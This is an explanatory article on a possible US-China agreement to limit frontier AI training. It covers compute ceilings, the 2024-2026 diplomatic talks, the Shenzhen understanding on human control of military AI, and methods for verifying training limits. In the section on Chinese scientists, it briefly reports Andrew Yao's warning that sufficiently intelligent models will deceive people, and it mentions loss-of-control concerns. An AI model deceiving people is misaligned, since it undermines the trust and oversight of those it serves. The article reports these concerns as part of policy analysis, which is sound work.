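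The draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient. Without that ban, the ceiling would soon lose its effect. If the compute needed for a given level of performance keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today could be matched with 10²⁴ in less than seven years.

States that stayed out of the proposed treaty would lose access to AI chips. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions and eventually with sabotage or force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't yet exist.

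Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposed a much looser ceiling of 10²⁷ operations in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), along with a cap on how fast a system may run. The ceiling would have allowed every model known at the time. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence instead. They expect each power to hold back because its rival could sabotage any project that threatened to produce a decisive lead. But a government would still need to know what its rival was building, and a mistake could start a war.

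### Cheating, monopoly and exclusion

The record of unverified promises between the two countries is mixed. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, although the decline had started before the deal. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. China also has reason to doubt American promises, since the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice.

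A treaty that worked might create a different problem, because two governments would decide who could run a large data centre and which research was too dangerous to publish. They could also use the treaty's monitoring system against competitors or critics. A freeze would also benefit companies that already have strong models, because nobody could legally train a better one.

The other 191 UN members would live under rules they hadn't written. Supporters of a US-China agreement can reply that few of these countries are trying to build frontier models and that all of them share the danger. They can also point to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which began as identical American and Soviet drafts in 1967. Other countries then won changes, including the promise to negotiate on disarmament.

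In practice, Washington and Beijing couldn't leave everyone else out, because they would need Taiwanese records to count chips, Dutch help to track chipmaking machines, and South Korean help to track memory. Those governments could ask for a say in return. A poor country with no part in the supply chain would have less to bargain with, so a fair treaty would have to promise it something, such as use of the monitored data centres.

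### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. The two governments held no second round before President Biden left office. He and Xi did publicly agree in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement included no way to verify compliance, and it required little of either country because neither had said it wanted to hand that decision to a machine.

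Unofficial contacts have lasted longer than official ones. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, an American who has spent seven years in one such dialogue, discusses the worries the US and China share about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks.

Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety in Beijing in May 2026. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials supported the idea because it would help Washington learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States.

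Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. In September he proposed that the countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. When Xi visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents.

Each government published its own version, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by ChinaTechNews staff, quotes both. The versions are almost identical, except for the name of the technology.

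| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name, September | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents", which it doesn't define | For "AI incidents", which it doesn't define |
| Shenzhen, November | Humans must be involved in major military operations | AI must always remain under human control |

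Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence", so the American title doesn't mean the talks are about the kind of system MIRI wants to prevent. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but in Xinhua's Chinese report of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump uses it while Xi refers to "artificial intelligence".

They also disagree about where the talks should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Xinhua reported that China's Foreign Ministry also promised to continue the dialogue, but called in the same statement for a central UN role.

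### Has the dialogue met?

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese and US officials held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in the United States in September, according to China's Commerce Ministry. That explains why both governments' texts refer to the "next" exchange.

It is unclear whether the November round took place. When a reporter asked in October for a date, China's Foreign Ministry referred the question to another department, according to Beijing Daily. Shortly before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said the summit would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither China's account of their meeting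 nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention a separate session of the dialogue.

Chinese negotiators had wanted the November round to settle details. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed possible topics after talking to people involved. The topics included what counts as a major risk, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and what should happen if one side fails to report. The governments have given no public sign that they have settled any of these, so the incident channel is still mostly a promise.

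A well-defined channel is useless if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. The planned dialogue could help build that habit. So could a memorandum on military crisis communications, which the two sides agreed in September to sign, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

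A two-country channel would also not directly help third countries. If an American model got into a hospital network in Brazil, the Chinese government might hear about it before the Brazilian government did.

### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent is the main source for what the leaders agreed in Shenzhen about military AI. He gave two versions in one television interview, which AsiaOne carried. In the first, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no major military operation should start without a human. The second version would allow a commander to approve an attack in which drones then chose their own targets, but the first might not.

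China's account includes only Xi's general call to keep AI under human control. That doesn't show Bessent was wrong, because official summit accounts leave things out. But the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons was clearer, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the new understanding would work. Compliance would also be very hard to check, because a foreign inspector can't see who made a decision inside a military command.

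Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The issues left over from Shenzhen are mostly about tariffs, including cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and the future of a trade truce. The two leaders could also reach an agreement on AI, but Washington has asked the G20 not to govern the technology, so any agreement would probably be bilateral.

### What would inspectors have to check?

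To enforce a ceiling on training, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips exist, where they are and what they are computing.

New chips would be fairly easy to count if China also opened its factories to inspectors, because few factories make them. Older chips are harder to count. If smuggled chips make up around a third of China's compute, an honest Chinese declaration would reveal large-scale violations of American law, so an agreement might have to begin with an amnesty.

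Software can help to locate a chip. A trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,000 kilometres away:

200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Nvidia said in late 2025 that it had built optional software of this kind. China may not trust the software, since its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoors" in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any.

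Satellites can find large data centres but not small ones. In 90 days, an H100 at 40% of its top speed does about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. A developer could therefore break MIRI's ceiling in that time with only about 325 of them:

10²⁴ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 325

These would use roughly as much electricity as a few hundred American homes, so they could fit in an ordinary office building. A run of 10²⁶ operations in the same time would need about 32,500 chips and a power supply that is much harder to hide. The higher ceiling would therefore be far easier to police, though it leaves a smaller margin of safety.

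Inspectors also have to find out what a known data centre is doing without copying its owner's secrets. One approach is to have the developer record digital fingerprints of its model at regular intervals during training. Inspectors then choose some intervals at random and repeat the calculations on a secure computer at the site. If the results match, the developer did the work it declared. Suppose it lied about 5% of the intervals and inspectors repeated 100 of them. The chance of catching it would be:

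1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The mathematical results are encouraging, but the method works only on computers that inspectors know about. Chips can also give slightly different results when they repeat the same calculation, so inspectors would have to tell harmless rounding differences from fraud.

| Method | State of development |
|---|---|
| Counting chips at factories | Ordinary inspection, but no treaty provides for it |
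| Finding large sites by satellite | In use, with wide margins of error |
| Locating chips by the delay in their replies | Software exists, but its use is optional |
| Monitoring the network connections between chips | Research |
| Repeating parts of a training run | Research |
| Chips that enforce limits themselves | Research |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Familiar from other fields, but untested for an AI treaty |

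*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, reviews these options and concludes that states could eventually use six largely independent approaches, so a cheat who got past one might still be caught by another. But engineers have yet to build or seriously test much of the equipment.

Before any of this is ready, the American and Chinese governments could require their own developers to declare training runs above some size, then exchange the totals. Neither could verify the other's figures at first, but if a declaration were false, inspectors would later have a specific claim to disprove.

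### Who wants a deal?

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could slow, or "deliberately pace", automated AI development.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

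The United States could adopt a wait of that length without China, because most estimates put China further behind than that. The shortest recent estimate of China's lag is 93 days, which would leave almost no margin. Any longer delay would be hard to defend in Washington unless China adopted it too.

Axios reported that David Sacks, who advises Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic could afford inspections that might ruin a small competitor. But Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, at a real commercial cost. The delay probably had little effect on safety, since forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

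The president matters more than the companies, and Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. An agreement between the two leaders wouldn't need the Senate, but the next president could abandon it.

Chinese leaders sound more willing. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects their statements. Xi called in July for measures to "forestall loss of control". Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large, obvious danger that nobody deals with. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN said humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

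Some prominent Chinese scientists go further. Andrew Yao has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Yi Zeng signed the 2023 call to pause giant AI experiments, and in April 2026 he told a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders that there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe. Both help lead China's AI safety institute, so they have some access to officials.

MIRI wants a treaty and chose statements that make one look possible. None of the officials it quotes offers to cap training in China, and most of them call for a broad framework, often under the UN. A Chinese government plan from August 2025 also aims for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 90% use by 2030. The plan is compatible with limits on the most dangerous systems, but it shows that Beijing does not want to slow AI in general. Calling for restraint is also easier for the country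 that is behind, because a fixed limit would let it catch up. An offer to admit inspectors would be much better evidence that China wants a deal.

### Do the chip controls make agreement harder?

The controls could help because they give the United States something to trade. It could offer China better chips for data centres that are open to inspectors, much as countries that accept safeguards get access to nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China would gain computing power that Huawei won't be able to supply for several years, and the United States would learn how Chinese companies use it. If China expelled the inspectors, the United States would stop supplying chips, but China would keep those already delivered.

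This bargain becomes less attractive to China as its own chip industry improves. China is already ordering few of the H200s it is allowed to buy. Outsiders would also find a growing supply of Chinese-made chips harder to count than chips from TSMC, so the export controls may be weakening chip counting, one of the best tools for verifying a treaty.

The export controls also feed distrust. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against one another, according to Xinhua's report of the White House talks. Chinese negotiators could fairly ask why they should accept a limit on training from a government whose declared aim is to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models at all.

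So far, though, the controls haven't stopped the talks. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen only days after BIS announced its new rule. On 16 November, shortly before the summit, a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry whether the San Francisco Declaration, which ten countries had just signed, would affect the summit. Spokesperson Mao Ning criticised "exclusive" circles but said the two sides were in contact about the meeting, according to China News Service. But China has broken off talks over other grievances, as in July 2024, when it suspended nuclear arms control talks because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

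Holding talks is a much smaller step than accepting inspections, though, and there is no public sign that Washington has offered to relax its export controls in return for inspections. After Shenzhen, Bessent said Trump had taken a "very firm line" on which chips China could buy.
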